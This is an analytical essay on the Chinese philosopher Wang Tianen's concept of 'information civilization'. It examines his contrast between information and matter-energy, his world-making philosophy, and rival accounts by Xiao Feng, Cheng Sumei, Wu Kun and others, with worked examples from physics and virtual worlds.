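# Wang Tianen's concept of information civilization and its philosophical foundations

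## What Wang Tianen means by information civilization

Information civilization (信息文明) is the Chinese philosopher Wang Tianen's name for a form of human life in which creating and sharing information is the leading activity and directs the use of matter and energy. Wang holds that humanity is now entering it. He contrasts it with matter-energy civilization (物能文明), his name for earlier agricultural and industrial ways of life, which rest on transforming physical things, for example by growing grain, smelting iron, or burning coal. Other Chinese philosophers also use the term, often in a more modest sense, for the stage of society that computers and networks brought about.

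Wang (王天恩, born 1954) comes from Lianhua in Jiangxi province and is a professor of philosophy at Shanghai University. In the author note to Wang (2020), *信息文明时代的造世哲学* ("Philosophy of World-Making in the Age of Information Civilization"), he lists his fields as the philosophy of information, information civilization, and the philosophical problems of big data and AI. He also lists the theory underlying them, which he defines as the study of description, stipulation (what we have to lay down before we can start thinking) and paradox. By 2024 he also had a post at the university's Institute of Intelligent Philosophy and Culture.

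Chinese philosophers regularly discuss "forms of civilization" (文明形态), which has also been a political phrase since 2021. That year, in a speech for the Communist Party's centenary, Xi Jinping said that China had created "a new form of human civilization". Liu and Deng (2022), in *中国式现代化作为文明新形态的理论阐释*, set out to explain what is new about it, and Feng (2024), in *从"发展"到"文明"*, argues that Chinese modernization has raised "development" to "civilization". Chinese scholars also disagree about "ecological civilization". Tian (2018), in *A Reverse Understanding of "Development"*, sorts their readings of the term into three: it exists alongside agricultural and industrial civilization, it is the highest stage of industrial civilization, or it is a total transformation. Information civilization can be read in much the same ways. Wang's work on it predates the 2021 slogan and has a separate philosophical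 background in the philosophy of information, which Wu Kun proposed in China in 1982, according to *A Reconsideration of Metatheories of Library and Information Science*. That school holds that matter and information both exist, while keeping to dialectical materialism.

### The definition of 2017

Wang's most compact statement in English is a seven-sentence conference abstract, *A Preliminary Investigation to the Information Civilization* (Wang, 2017), which describes information civilization in four ways.

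It is, to begin with, a civilization "relative to the civilization of matter and energy". Information is neither of the two, Wang writes, but it needs matter as its carrier and energy for its communication. A carrier is the physical thing that holds the information: ink, a brain, a chip. So Wang does not think that information floats free of the physical world. A letter needs paper, and somebody has to take it to the post. His point is that what the letter tells its reader is a different sort of thing from the paper and the postman's effort. (His main reason is that nature conserves matter and energy, while people can create information.)

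It is also a civilization of sharing, because a person who passes information on still has it. Wang adds the phrase "public information symmetrization", which he does not explain in the abstract. Economists call information asymmetric when one party to a deal knows more than the other, so the phrase probably means that such gaps close across the public as a whole.

Wang's next phrase, "an enslaving material civilization based on information mechanism", is the most oddly worded. It refers to enslaving things, not people, since Wang writes in the following sentence that human activity is increasingly becoming information activity that controls matter and energy. An engineer who changes what a steelworks does that afternoon by editing a line of code would be an example.

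Last, Wang calls information civilization the one that best suits human nature, because it rests on creative construction (创构), his term for bringing something new into being as a whole rather than describing or altering what already exists. In the 2020 article, he states the premise that creating is the activity that best suits human nature.

These are four different kinds of claim. The statement about matter and energy is metaphysical and, if true, has always been true. Sharing follows from a property of information, but that property doesn't guarantee that people actually share. Control over things is a trend that one could in principle measure. The remark about human nature is partly praise. Wang also wavers on what sort of thing information civilization is. He calls it "the information layer of human civilization", which suggests something that every society has had to some degree. But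 in the last sentence of the abstract, he says that history reaches the civilization of human nature only in the information age, which makes information civilization a historical period.

### Two senses of the term

In 2020 Wang addressed part of this difficulty by separating two concepts of information civilization. In the first, it is the third stage after agricultural and industrial civilization and rests on information technology in general. In the second, it contrasts with the whole of matter-energy civilization, which includes both agriculture and industry. This second concept has big data and AI as its "ontological" basis, meaning that they change what exists as well as what tools people have. Wang considers it the more fundamental concept and links it to a shift from an age of mainly describing the world to an age of mainly constructing it.

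Three familiar objects show how much work the distinction does.

A telegraph message in 1860 travelled as pulses of current, with the wire as its carrier, a battery supplying the energy and no paper making the journey. It therefore fits everything in the first description of 2017. Railway companies used the telegraph to keep trains from meeting on a single track, so information was controlling matter and energy too. The telegraph is also plainly information technology in general, which should count towards the third-stage sense, although it belongs to the industrial age. Wang's defender can reply that one device does not make a civilization and that the leading activity is what matters, since most people in 1860 farmed or made things. That seems right, but the reply depends entirely on what "leading" means, and Wang gives no measure for it in the abstract or in the 2020 article. Hours worked,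 share of output and dependence would each give a different starting date.

The printed book is a harder case for Wang. It spreads the same text to thousands of readers, and its owner can lend it, which many digital services do not allow. A novelist also creates something new. Wang's answer has to come from his remark that information technology did not bring information into the world. He holds that it gave information a digital code, which lets people move from reshaping existing things to creating new ones. A printed recipe, for example, needs a cook to follow it, whereas a program carries out its own steps. This difference does separate digital information from books and telegraphs, but it does not follow from the fact that information is neither matter nor energy, since that is equally true of the information in a book.

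A data centre falls inside both senses and is about the purest case of the second, but it is also a building full of metal that draws a great deal of power. Zhao and Mi (2025), in *人类智能文明新形态* ("A New Form of Human Intelligent Civilization"), report that training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, took as much electricity as 130 American households use in a year. They add that the computing power needed to sustain AI's growth doubles roughly every 100 days. These figures are consistent with Wang's definition, which includes energy, but they rule out reading it to mean that an information civilization leaves matter and energy behind or even uses less of them. Wang claims that matter and energy increasingly take on the character of carriers, while information is the protagonist. The stones of a cathedral also serve a message, however, so this ranking alone does not distinguish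 the present from earlier periods either, and the second sense needs its reference to big data and AI.

The two senses therefore give information civilization different starting dates. A payroll computer of the 1970s belongs to it in the first sense but probably not in the second. The second sense, which contrasts information civilization with all earlier history, starts later.

### How the concept grew

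In the 2020 article, Wang cites his earlier work for each thesis. The oldest work he cites on information civilization is *信息文明论* ("On Information Civilization"), from 2015, which he cites for the contrast with matter-energy civilization as a whole. The larger of the two senses was therefore present from the start.

Two of the works he cites appear under a slightly different name, Wang Tiansi (王天思). One, a 2016 article on causality in big data, is the only work under either name in that list from the leading journal 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*). He cites it for the shift from an age of description to an age of creative construction. The other, from 2017, concerns the informational way in which human beings exist, and he draws on it for his statement that a human being is at root a body of information with an organism as its carrier. The two names probably belong to one person, since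 Wang Tianen relies on these papers for theses central to his own account and never presents them as somebody else's position. This is not certain, because his author notes of 2020 and 2022 mention no second name. The attribution matters because the praise of a "human nature civilization" needs a premise from the 2017 paper, that people are informational beings, to support the view that a civilization built on information would suit them.

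From 2018, Wang applied the concept to other branches of philosophy. In an article that year on the arts, he sees the carrier of artistic language moving from atoms to bits and the work of art from expression towards construction. In 2019 he turned to the ethics of making worlds, an idea he credits to Zhai Zhenming's earlier work on virtual reality. Another 2019 article discusses the stipulations of thought, which are the settings of quantity, quality, method and model that people must fix before they can know anything. Wang thinks these settings usually remain implicit when people describe a world and become explicit when they have to build one.

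The 2020 article brings these ideas together by distinguishing two kinds of philosophy. Philosophy so far has mostly been world-explaining philosophy (释世哲学), which reflects on explaining a world that already exists. Information civilization also calls for world-making philosophy (造世哲学), which reflects on constructing new layers of the world. Wang (2022) turns to existence itself in *大数据的存在论意蕴* ("The Ontological Implication of Big Data"). In the abstract, he describes big data as an information world distinct from the world of matter and energy, and writes of an "upgrade" of existence as things go online and join the same network as the data about them. Wang (2024), in *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开*, applies the framework to Marx and Engels on labour.

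Over these years Wang's claims grew larger, but he based them on a narrower set of technologies. The English abstract of 2017 does not mention big data or AI, but three years later they are the basis of the deeper sense. This defines the concept more clearly, but it also ties a thesis about all of human history to the technologies of one decade.

### Other accounts of the same change

Xiao Feng, a philosopher of technology, treats information civilization as a stage of social development and identifies its features from current information technology. The abstract of Xiao (2015), *基于技术哲学视野的信息文明特征*, lists five: productive power based on information, information resources that matter more than material ones, an information economy, an age of information consumption, and the spread of an "information spirit". Xiao uses technology to explain all of them, on the principle that a particular technology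 produces a particular form of civilization, but he allows that society also shapes information technology.

This is close to Wang's first sense, and it has the advantage that one can check several of the marks against economic data. Wang would accept most of the list, but while Xiao explains the civilization by its technology, Wang thinks the technology releases something that information could always do by its nature. This difference is smaller than it looks, because once Wang rests the second sense on big data and AI, he too needs a particular technology to produce a particular civilization.

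Cheng Sumei, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argues for a sharper break. Cheng (2015), in *Informational Civilization's Challenge to Philosophy*, grants that people use the term much like "information society" and "post-industry society", but holds that it differs in meaning because it stresses a transformation of civilization. At the 2017 conference in Gothenburg where Wang presented his definition, Cheng (2017), in *The meaning of Information Civilization and Its Contemporary Value*, went further and claimed that information civilization is neither a consequence nor an extension of industrial civilization. It is hard to believe that it is literally not a consequence, since industry produces the chips, cables and power stations. The claim is more plausible as one about values, which is what Cheng's reasons concern. In Cheng's view, industrial civilization grew from a separation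 of science and faith, treated science as a tool for controlling the world, and pursued the greatest personal material gain, whereas information civilization grows from interconnection.

Cheng and Wang both see a new form of civilization, but they disagree about control. Cheng considers control of the world a mark of the passing industrial order, while Wang considers control of matter and energy a mark of the new civilization. If Wang is right, information civilization uses better means to achieve the industrial aim of control. This is a kind of continuity with industry that his second sense of the term tends to obscure.

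Zhao Le and Mi Huaquan, who teach Marxism at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, prefer the label "intelligent civilization" (智能文明). They give it three features: people govern intelligent technology with rules and ethics, society's production and government become intelligent, and the whole aims at free and all-round human development. Cheng sees a break with industrial civilization, but Zhao and Mi see intelligent civilization as still developing inside it, as AI reworks industrial structures. In the near term, their account fits the data centre better than Cheng's formula does.

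Zhao and Mi differ more deeply from Wang in how they distinguish civilizations. Following Marx and Engels, they divide them by the mode of material production and its accompanying social order: slave, feudal, capitalist and, in future, communist. Intelligent civilization therefore has a capitalist and a socialist version. They grant that the capitalist version has a head start but expect the socialist one to have more room to develop. Their evidence for this is thin. They mostly cite the low cost and open release of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, but companies in a capitalist economy can also cut costs and publish models. Still, their question about ownership is a good one to ask of Wang, who leaves ownership out of his definition. They describe platforms that hold data privately and turn it into lasting profit. Where that happens, being able to share information without loss does little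 to even out knowledge as Wang expects.

They also classify data that AI systems have collected, labelled, cleaned and used in training as a new kind of *material* resource for labour, which people can reproduce and reuse. Wang could not accept this classification, because it implies that a society that runs on data still works on matter and so cannot form the second side of Wang's larger contrast.

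## Why Wang sets information apart from matter and energy

Behind Wang's contrast between two kinds of civilization is an argument about information itself. He gives it near the start of the 2020 article, in little more than a paragraph. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Information is neither matter nor energy.
2. Conservation laws govern matter and energy, so people can only transform them. No such law governs information, and people can create it where there was none.
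3. Creating is the activity that best suits human nature, and human beings are themselves informational at root, with an organism as their carrier.
4. So a civilization that rests on information differs in kind from all those that rested on matter and energy, and it suits human nature best.

The conclusion also requires an assumption that Wang leaves unstated, which is that a civilization's character comes from the kind of thing people work on in its leading activity. He has a separate argument that starts from the fact that people can share information without losing it.

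### Wiener's remark

Wang starts from a statement by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines: "Information is information, not matter or energy." Wang considers this the most fundamental statement anyone has made about information. The surrounding passage, reproduced by MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, is about computers. Wiener denies that a mechanical brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile, or gives it off as energy as a muscle does. He adds that no materialism can survive unless it admits that information is neither matter nor energy.

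Wiener was therefore telling materialists what their doctrine had to accommodate. Wang goes beyond what Wiener wrote when he takes the sentence to mean that information is equal to matter and energy as a foundation for a civilization.

Chinese philosophers had particular reason to notice the remark. Liu Gang (2014), in *信息的哲学研究在中国* ("The Philosophical Study of Information in China"), recounts that Chinese discussion of information began with Wiener's cybernetics rather than Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information without regard to its meaning. After a meeting in 1964, translators published twelve papers on cybernetics, and then a volume of 33 papers by Soviet and East European scholars. Five of these dealt with information, including one on Lenin's theory of reflection and one on materialist and idealist views of the concept, so the question of how information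 fits into materialism came up early.

Wiener's sentence does not define information. Numbers, debts, promises and the rules of chess are also neither matter nor energy, so anyone who wants to build a theory of history on information has to say how it differs from these.

### Information as a relation of receiving

Wang later offered his own definition in a short conference paper with Wang Xi, *A Receptive-Relation Understanding of Information Paradigm Change* (Wang and Wang, 2023). They define information as a "receptive relation" that is based on matter and energy but is neither of them. They arrive at this definition by criticizing three older approaches, which a lighthouse can illustrate. The first places the information in the source, so it is already in the lighthouse. The second identifies it with the signal, the pattern of flashes. In the third, the receiver supplies it, as when a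 sailor reads the flashes as a warning of rocks.

Wang and Wang object that the source view makes information a kind of matter, the signal view equates it with its carrier, and the receiver view makes it as subjective as beauty. In their account, the information is the relation that forms when the sailor takes in the flashes and responds to them.

Defining information as a relation fills the gap that Wiener left. A relation is neither matter nor energy, but it can exist only between things, which explains why information depends on the physical world. However, the definition is too broad. Wang and Wang illustrate receptivity with plants, which receive and respond to nutrients and sunlight. A plant bends towards sunlight, which looks like a response to information, but it also takes in energy from the light. The paper gives no rule for telling the two apart, although the definition is meant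 to separate information from energy.

Their favourite example is quantum observation. They regard a quantum phenomenon as itself information because it is a product of observation. But a detector will register a particle when no one is present, so the example is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on the receptivity of organisms.

### Creation from nothing

In the 2020 article, Wang writes that information is not conserved and that all of it originates in creation, which makes something out of nothing in the ontological sense that it adds to what exists. By contrast, people can only explain nature and alter it within limits.

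Wang is right about matter and energy. Mass can turn into other forms of energy, but the total energy of an isolated system stays the same, so his compound word 物能 (matter-energy) fits well. His inference from conservation is weaker. A joiner who makes a chair creates something new without adding to the world's stock of matter. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, isn't conserved either. It increases when ice melts in a warm room, but it is still accepted as a physical quantity.

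Physicists also have a sense of "information" in which it neither appears nor disappears. Suppose that a closed system could be in any of several exact states, and that it is in state *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. The uncertainty about it is then

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

If the laws of physics take every distinct state to a distinct later state, the probabilities move to new states but keep their values, so H does not change. On this view, burning a letter destroys the message in practice, but someone who knew the exact state of the ash, smoke and light could in principle reconstruct the page.

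It is uncertain whether this is a law of nature. Krzanowski (2025), reviewing modern theories in *Information*, lists whether conservation laws for information exist as the first open research question, and finds no agreement on what information is. Oddly, Wang and Wang concede more to the physicists, calling the conservation of information an inevitable conclusion of physics. They consider its conflict with the obvious fact that people create information the most basic dilemma in the field.

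Wang and Wang address the contradiction by distinguishing information from its encoding, such as ink marks or magnetized spots on a disk. They do not spell out the rest, but they seem to mean that whatever physics conserves belongs to the encoding, while the relation of receiving is new each time it occurs. This removes the contradiction but gives "information" two meanings.

Once the meanings of information are separated, Wang's sharp contrast turns out to depend on comparing matter at the level of its smallest physical details with information at the level of daily life. Energy is conserved at the physical level, but information, in the physicist's sense, may be conserved there as well. At the level of daily life, both poems and chairs are created and lost.

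### The price of a bit, and the carrier

Wang and Wang's example of the source view is "Information Is Physical", a 1991 article by the physicist Rolf Landauer. Landauer is best known for a lower limit on the energy that it takes to erase information, which he had derived thirty years earlier. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one, and the entropy of the cell falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T* they do so by taking up heat of at least *kT* ln 2. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to

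(1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

The amount is tiny. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would in principle be enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, although real chips use far more than the minimum.

Landauer's bound supports Wang's distinction between information and energy in one respect, and it does not show that information is energy. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the same whatever the bit means, and it halves if the memory is at 150 K instead of 300 K, although the bit itself is no different. But the bound does rule out a realm of information exempt from thermodynamics, because any device with a finite memory that keeps taking in new information must eventually erase old information, which takes energy.

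Wang's 2017 definition already contains a reply, since it includes the carrier and the energy for communication. Other writers on information in China agree with him. Miao (2010), in *Exploring the Information Carrier*, holds that there is no "bare information" without a carrier. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Informational Ecology*, Wang Tianen and Wang Jinyun (2017) build the point into a larger scheme of four levels, with the network of matter and energy at the base and the flow, production and creation of information above it.

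The reply preserves much of Wang's contrast between information and both matter and energy. One thing can depend on another without being identical to it, a point that Krzanowski reports from a 2022 conference on information and computing in nature. A melody needs air, a page or a disk, but it can pass from one to another and remain the same melody, which a lump of iron cannot do. Wang can therefore still claim that information differs from its carrier and that people produce new content.

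The phrase "out of nothing" is harder to defend. A new poem requires paper, food for the poet, and a language that other people made, so the phrase can only mean that the poem's particular content did not exist before. Matter-energy and information also cannot be alternative foundations for a civilization, as the data centre example showed. This applies to big data too, although Wang sets it apart in the 2022 abstract.

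The later definition also complicates Wang's talk of carriers. If information is a relation between a source and a receiver, a sheet of paper holds an encoding rather than information, and information exists when somebody reads the encoding. Wang probably means this, but it implies that books nobody is reading contain less information than his 2017 wording suggests.

### Wu Kun's different conclusion from the same premise

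Wang could answer the example of the chair by saying that the new thing about it is its design, which is information. Wu Kun, the founder of Chinese philosophy of information, had already argued this. According to *Information Philosophy in China* (Li, 2011), an admiring survey of Wu's career, Wu reasoned that people can change the form of matter but cannot create or destroy it. Information, however, is not conserved, so human production can only be the production of information. Wu turned to these questions in 1994, two decades before Wang's paper *On Information Civilization*.

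Wang's premise about conservation was already present in Chinese philosophy. Wu applied it to all human production, including ploughing, while Wang uses it to set one age apart from the rest. Wu's conclusion follows more directly, because if information is the only thing people can truly create, this was as true of the first potters as it is of programmers.

Wang partly recognizes the difficulty. In the 2020 article, he grants that people have created things in an engineering sense for almost as long as they have known anything, but he says that only information makes creation in the full sense possible. The potter had information too, however. As with the printed book, any argument for a break in history has to rest on digital technology rather than on the premise itself.

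The two philosophers also divide up existence differently. According to Li, Wu began in 1980 from the traditional division of the world into matter and spirit and asked what could link them. His answer was information, which he defined as the way matter's existence and state show themselves. It has three basic forms, which tree rings can illustrate. The rings record dry years whether or not anybody looks (information in itself), a botanist who counts them grasps that record (information for itself), and a planner who uses the count to imagine a future drought makes something new from it (regenerated information). By the late 1980s, Wu was describing all of nature as a dual existence of matter and information.

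Wu's account therefore implies that nature was full of information before anyone could receive it, whereas Wang holds that information requires reception, so the unread rings contain at most an encoding. DNA is the hard case for Wang because it functioned long before people existed, and Wang and Wang call it the "final fortress" for their theory. They can presumably say that the cell receives the information. Wang's claim that all information originates in creation then has to include creation by cells, which weakens its connection with human creativity.

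Wu's framework is also compatible with a more physical view than Wang's. Wu wrote *The Informational Stance* (Wu and Brenner, 2013) with Joseph Brenner, whose logic of real processes has energy as its only material category. Brenner regards the production, transfer and reception of information as energetic processes. A philosopher can therefore give information a basic place in philosophy, as Wu and Brenner both do, without setting it against energy.

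Luciano Floridi, the best-known philosopher of information in the West, starts from a narrower question and defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true. Wu and Brenner say his work focuses on the lowest semantic levels of information and their quantitative properties, which provides a basis for addressing questions of value and meaning. Floridi's approach has an advantage over Wang's because it gives conditions that one can check, which exclude garbled messages and false reports. Wang and Wang cite Floridi among those who tend to treat information as a relation, but think this work does not establish a new paradigm.

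### Informational beings

Wang's remaining premise is that people are informational beings with organisms as their carriers. The text of a letter can be moved from paper to screen, or copied. If a person is literally information that the body only carries, then a person could in principle move to another carrier, and two copies of somebody would have an equal claim to be the original. Many philosophers reject this, and Wang does not argue for it in the 2020 article. A milder reading is that people live by learning, speaking and planning, as well as by eating. This is easy to accept and fits the idea of information as a relation of receiving, but it is just as true of people in earlier civilizations, such as medieval farmers.

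Wang's essay on Marx and Engels gives some support for the claim about creativity. Marx and Engels wrote both of abolishing labour and of labour as a person's first need. In his 2024 abstract, Wang proposes to reconcile the two ideas by distinguishing repetitive toil, which should be abolished, from free, creative activity, which people need. On this view, creative information work gives labour back the meaning that repetition had taken from it.

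This reading, though attractive, weakens the contrast between information and matter. In the same abstract, Wang says that repetition takes the meaning out of digital labour too. A clerk who types addresses into a database all day works only with information, but creates much less than a joiner designing a wooden chair. By Wang's own reasoning, creative work suits human nature whatever the medium, so an information civilization would suit people only to the extent that it gave them such work.

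### Apples and ideas

Wang's argument from sharing does not depend on any of this. He illustrates it in the 2020 article with a saying he credits to George Bernard Shaw: if two people exchange apples, each still has one apple, but if they exchange ideas, each has two.

Shaw almost certainly did not make the comparison between apples and ideas, though Wang's argument does not depend on who made it. Sylvester (2019), in *Did George Bernard Shaw Say A Quote Comparing Apples To Ideas?*, rated the attribution false after finding no evidence that Shaw ever said or wrote it. Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, names Shaw as a candidate for Britain's leading "quote magnet" and recalls his complaint that misquotations followed him around the world. Jefferson did make the same point, much earlier, in a passage reprinted in Macmillan's *Thomas Jefferson on the Economics of Ideas*. Whoever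 receives an idea from me, he wrote, learns something "without lessening mine", just as someone who lights a candle from mine leaves me with no less light.

Sharing ideas is different from creating them. When two people with one idea each exchange ideas, each ends up with two, but no new idea has been created. Someone can also create ideas without sharing them, as in a secret diary. Wang suggests a connection when he adds that an exchange of two ideas may yield more than two, perhaps even whole worlds. Combining ideas often does produce new ones, but that takes someone's effort beyond the exchange itself.

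The strongest of Wang's contrasts between information and matter is that people can share information without losing it. A design for a chair can be in two houses at once, unlike the chair itself. But sharing preserves only the content of the information, not always its value. A trader who passes on a tip about a share price still knows the tip but may no longer profit from it. Receiving information can also take much longer than receiving an object. Handing over an apple takes a second, while a pupil learning calculus gives up a year that could have been spent on something else.

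People can also stop others from sharing information. A patent lets its holder forbid others to use an invention they understand, even though Jefferson thought nature had made ideas incapable of exclusive ownership. Copyright restricts copying, and firms keep formulas secret or encrypt files. Such restrictions often exist because copying is so easy, since an author whose book anyone may reprint can find it hard to earn a living. Wang's "public information symmetrization" is therefore one of several possible outcomes. He seems to allow for this in his work with Wang Jinyun, where they make the interaction of information symmetry and asymmetry the basic principle by which information ecology develops in human society.

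## From describing the world to constructing it

The nature of information alone cannot set the present apart from earlier ages, so Wang needs to identify something people do with digital information that they could not do before. He proposes creative construction, the making of something new as a whole. In the abstract of Wang (2021), *大数据和创构认识论* ("Big Data and Creatructive Epistemology"), he adds that such construction generates information.

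In the 2020 article, Wang argues that people who describe a world mostly work up from particular things to the whole, while people who construct one start from the whole and work down to the details. For example, a team building a virtual island where dropped stones float upwards needs at least a rough idea of the whole island before it can place a single stone. The team has to decide what weight is, how fast time runs, and whether one solid thing can pass through another, whereas a boatbuilder starts with timber that already has a weight and a grain. Wang adds that describers also begin with some sense of the whole, though usually an unconscious one, and that the two directions influence each other as work goes on.

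The direction of work is a poor test, though. A cathedral's architect also starts with a plan of the whole, while programmers often write one small piece and find out later what it belongs to. Wang also writes that construction now extends to setting the laws by which things exist. This is a much better test, because no architect can choose the strength of gravity. Wang thinks big data gives people the platform for making worlds, but the programmers of the 1962 computer game *Spacewar!* had already used this power without big data when they wrote in gravity that pulled spaceships towards a star.

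### Two worlds and two philosophies

Wang distinguishes the primary world (原生世界), which natural evolution produced, from the secondary world (次生世界), which people construct on top of it. The secondary world depends on the primary one but is closer to daily life, and Wang compares it to an interface. For example, a clerk who works in a payroll system all day deals with its rules more often than with geology. Wang expects the secondary world to shape people's prospects more and more.

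World-explaining philosophy is about the first world and world-making philosophy is about the second. Wang holds that the two philosophies are mirror images, meaning that each old question has a new counterpart. For example, philosophers have long asked how people can know a thing that already exists, and they can now also ask how people know a thing they are still making. The two worlds don't have to match, since the island need not resemble anything in nature.

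The mirror is most useful for showing what descriptions take for granted. A geologist never has to state that two stones cannot occupy the same place, but the island's designers have to write a rule for collisions, or the stones will pass through each other. This is an example of the "stipulations of thought" that Wang described in 2019, and a reader can accept the point while rejecting the rest of the theory.

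The two worlds are less symmetrical than the mirror image suggests. Chinese has two common translations of "ontology", and Wang assigns one to each world. He uses 本体论, the study of what is fundamental, for the primary world and 存在论, the study of existence, for the secondary. But he also says that the second term covers the first, so the two terms are not exact counterparts. The worlds are also unequal because the island disappears if the servers stop, while the geologist's stones remain.

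Wang connects this to the best-known of Marx's "Theses on Feuerbach", written in 1845, in which Marx says that philosophers have only interpreted the world in different ways, while the point is to change it. Wang adds that people first interpreted the world, then also changed it, and now construct one. He presents this as the development of Marx's own logic in a new age.

But Marx was writing about changing society, and a company can build the island without changing who owns the company or what it pays. The fourth thesis is also awkward for Wang. In it, Marx argues that people set up a religious world above the earthly one because of conflicts within earthly life, and he wants people to remove those conflicts in practice. A Marxist could similarly argue that people may move to the island because their own town has become hard to live in. Wang opens his article by suggesting that people are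 now making a digital "God", but he does not discuss the fourth thesis.

Wang's best reply is that the secondary world affects the primary one. Software that assigns shifts in a warehouse changes when the workers sleep. This answers the charge of escapism, but it also makes construction one more way of changing the world, which Marx's verb "change" already covers.

### A new layer, or the old one rearranged?

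Wang's 2022 article on big data makes the largest claim about what construction adds. According to the abstract, the "upgrade" of existence includes putting things online, but it also adds a higher dimension to processes and to people's understanding of them, and people and the world develop together at the level of information. Wang links this to a shift in philosophy from substances, which exist by themselves, to relations.

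A harbour crane shows what this might mean. Once the crane is online, sensors report each load, a program predicts when a cable will wear out, and an operator in another city can move the arm. The crane has new relations and can do new things. If what a thing is depends on its relations, then Wang can say that the crane's existence has changed. On that view, however, insuring the crane for the first time also changed its existence, because that gave it a new relation too. "Upgrade" also suggests improvement, but remote control makes it possible for a hacker to move the crane.

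The floating stone is a better test because it has no physical original. The philosopher David Chalmers would give Wang some support here, since he argues in *The Virtual and the Real* (2018) that virtual objects are real digital objects rather than fictions. *Virtual Realism* (Beisbart, 2019) sets out one of the arguments for this view. Virtual objects seem to cause things, as when the stone knocks a bird off a branch and the player sees it happen. The actual cause is a digital object, roughly a data structure that depends on processes in the computer's hardware. So the virtual stone is that digital object.

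Beisbart thinks this view counts too many things as real. Cosmologists run simulations in which dark matter particles clump into galaxies, and the programs output the particles' positions as lists of numbers. If the virtual stone is real, the simulated galaxies should be too, along with the molecules and markets in other simulations. Seeing the stone through a headset doesn't set it apart, since a scientist could feed the galaxies into a headset too. Beisbart prefers to say that the computer describes a fictional model, much as a novel describes a town. Chalmers (2020) responded in *The Virtual as the Digital* by clarifying what digital objects and data structures are.

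Wang needs more than either Beisbart or Chalmers offers. On Beisbart's view, the secondary world is an elaborate fiction. The stone is real if Chalmers is right, but it consists of processes in a silicon and copper machine that belongs to the primary world. The stone can therefore be real and still be an arrangement of what already existed.

The island is still, in one reasonable sense, a new layer. "Stones float upwards" is true there, people can rely on it, and nobody could guess it from the properties of silicon. Computer scientists work with such levels all the time. But money and chess are also layers in this sense, and they are much older than computers. The island is also less detailed than a natural world. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, points out that virtual worlds always implement their source material selectively. A geologist can crack open a real stone and find a fossil that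 nobody put there, but the virtual stone has an inside only if the designers, or a program they wrote, supplied one.

Even Wang's favourite piece of etymology fits the more modest reading. He says that *ordinateur*, the French word for a computer, originally meant a world-making God. But Jacques Perret, the Latin scholar who proposed the word to IBM in 1955, explained it as an old adjective for God as the one who puts order into the world, which is different from making a world out of nothing.

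### Algorithms as compressed practice

Designers make the island through algorithms, and Wang describes an algorithm as practice that people have compressed and stored as theory. Scientists' laws of nature describe regularities that already exist, but he says an algorithm is itself the law by which something new comes into being.

A small calculation shows what is right about this. Suppose the designers want a stone to accelerate upwards at 2 metres per second, every second. After three seconds, the textbook formula puts it at a height of

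½ × 2 × 3² = 9 m

The program, however, works in steps of a sixtieth of a second. At each step it increases the stone's speed and then moves the stone by the new speed times the length of the step. After 180 steps the height is

2 × (1/60)² × (180 × 181)/2 = 9.05 m

On the island the stone is at 9.05 metres. The formula is only an approximation, and the program settles what happens.

Yet if the designers had promised a customer exactly 9 metres, they would say the program was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports a distinction by Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computing. When a system fails to match a *model*, people revise the model, but when it fails to match a *specification*, they repair the system. A visitor who writes "stones accelerate upwards at 2 m/s²" after watching the island has made a model, and a designer who writes the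 same sentence before building it has made a specification. Wang's contrast between laws and algorithms is therefore sound, but much of it comes from how people use a text, and it applies equally to the drawings for a bridge.

A machine can carry out an algorithm, but not a drawing. Several steps still lie between the designers' intention and the moving stone, and something can go wrong at each: a specification, an algorithm, source code, machine code and a running processor. An algorithm on paper does not move anything, and Wang partly accepts this, since he says that algorithms lose their meaning apart from practice.

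Wang supports his view with a remark by the computer scientist Robin Hill that an algorithm must "do" and not "be". But Hill made the remark to distinguish instructions from definitions. Defining the factorial of *n* as *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1 doesn't tell anyone to calculate anything, and for Hill such a definition is not yet an algorithm. In *What an Algorithm Is*, Hill (2016) also denies that running an algorithm is the algorithm itself, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's idea that the algorithm already is practice.

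Wang's larger claim is that construction reunites knowing and doing, which explainers of the world kept apart. This is plausible for the designers, who learn what their idea of gravity entails by running it, watching stones get stuck under roofs, and changing the rule. It is much less plausible for the algorithm. In the classical definitions reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an algorithm's steps must be simple enough to follow without insight, so whatever follows them needs no theory. In the view of the computer scientist Peter Naur, described in the same entry, the theory of a program is knowledge that its programmers hold and need in order to modify the program well. If the whole team leaves, the stones keep rising, but the people who take over may not know why the stones stop at the treetops. Stader (2024), in *Algorithms Don't Have A Future*, likewise argues that human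 judgement gives computational structures their meaning and purpose.

Wang also thinks that people who make worlds can be idealists. He says that people who have to adapt to a world learn from its resistance, whereas in an algorithm the ideal and the real are one. This is doubtful, because designers have to work within budgets. The island's designers may want every grain of sand to obey gravity separately, but find that no computer they can afford will run such a simulation.

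### Facts, values and bugs

Wang also concludes from construction that facts and values return to unity. He writes that a fact in the constructed world has value as one of its properties, and that value grows within facts. The island seems to support him, because a value explains a physical fact there. Stones rise on it because somebody thought a dreamlike place would be good to visit.

He is right that designers cannot avoid such choices. *Algorithm*, a draft essay published by Culture Digitally, suggests that the socially important ones are which problem engineers pick, how they model it, what goal they choose and how they make that goal measurable. A feed that ranks news by clicks, for example, reflects a judgement about what news is for, even if nobody on the team discussed it.

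We can still distinguish the fact from the value. Suppose the floating stones make players seasick. The players agree with the designers that the stones rise but disagree about whether they should. The designers' values led them to make the stones rise, much as a wish for shade can lead someone to plant a tree, but people can judge the result separately.

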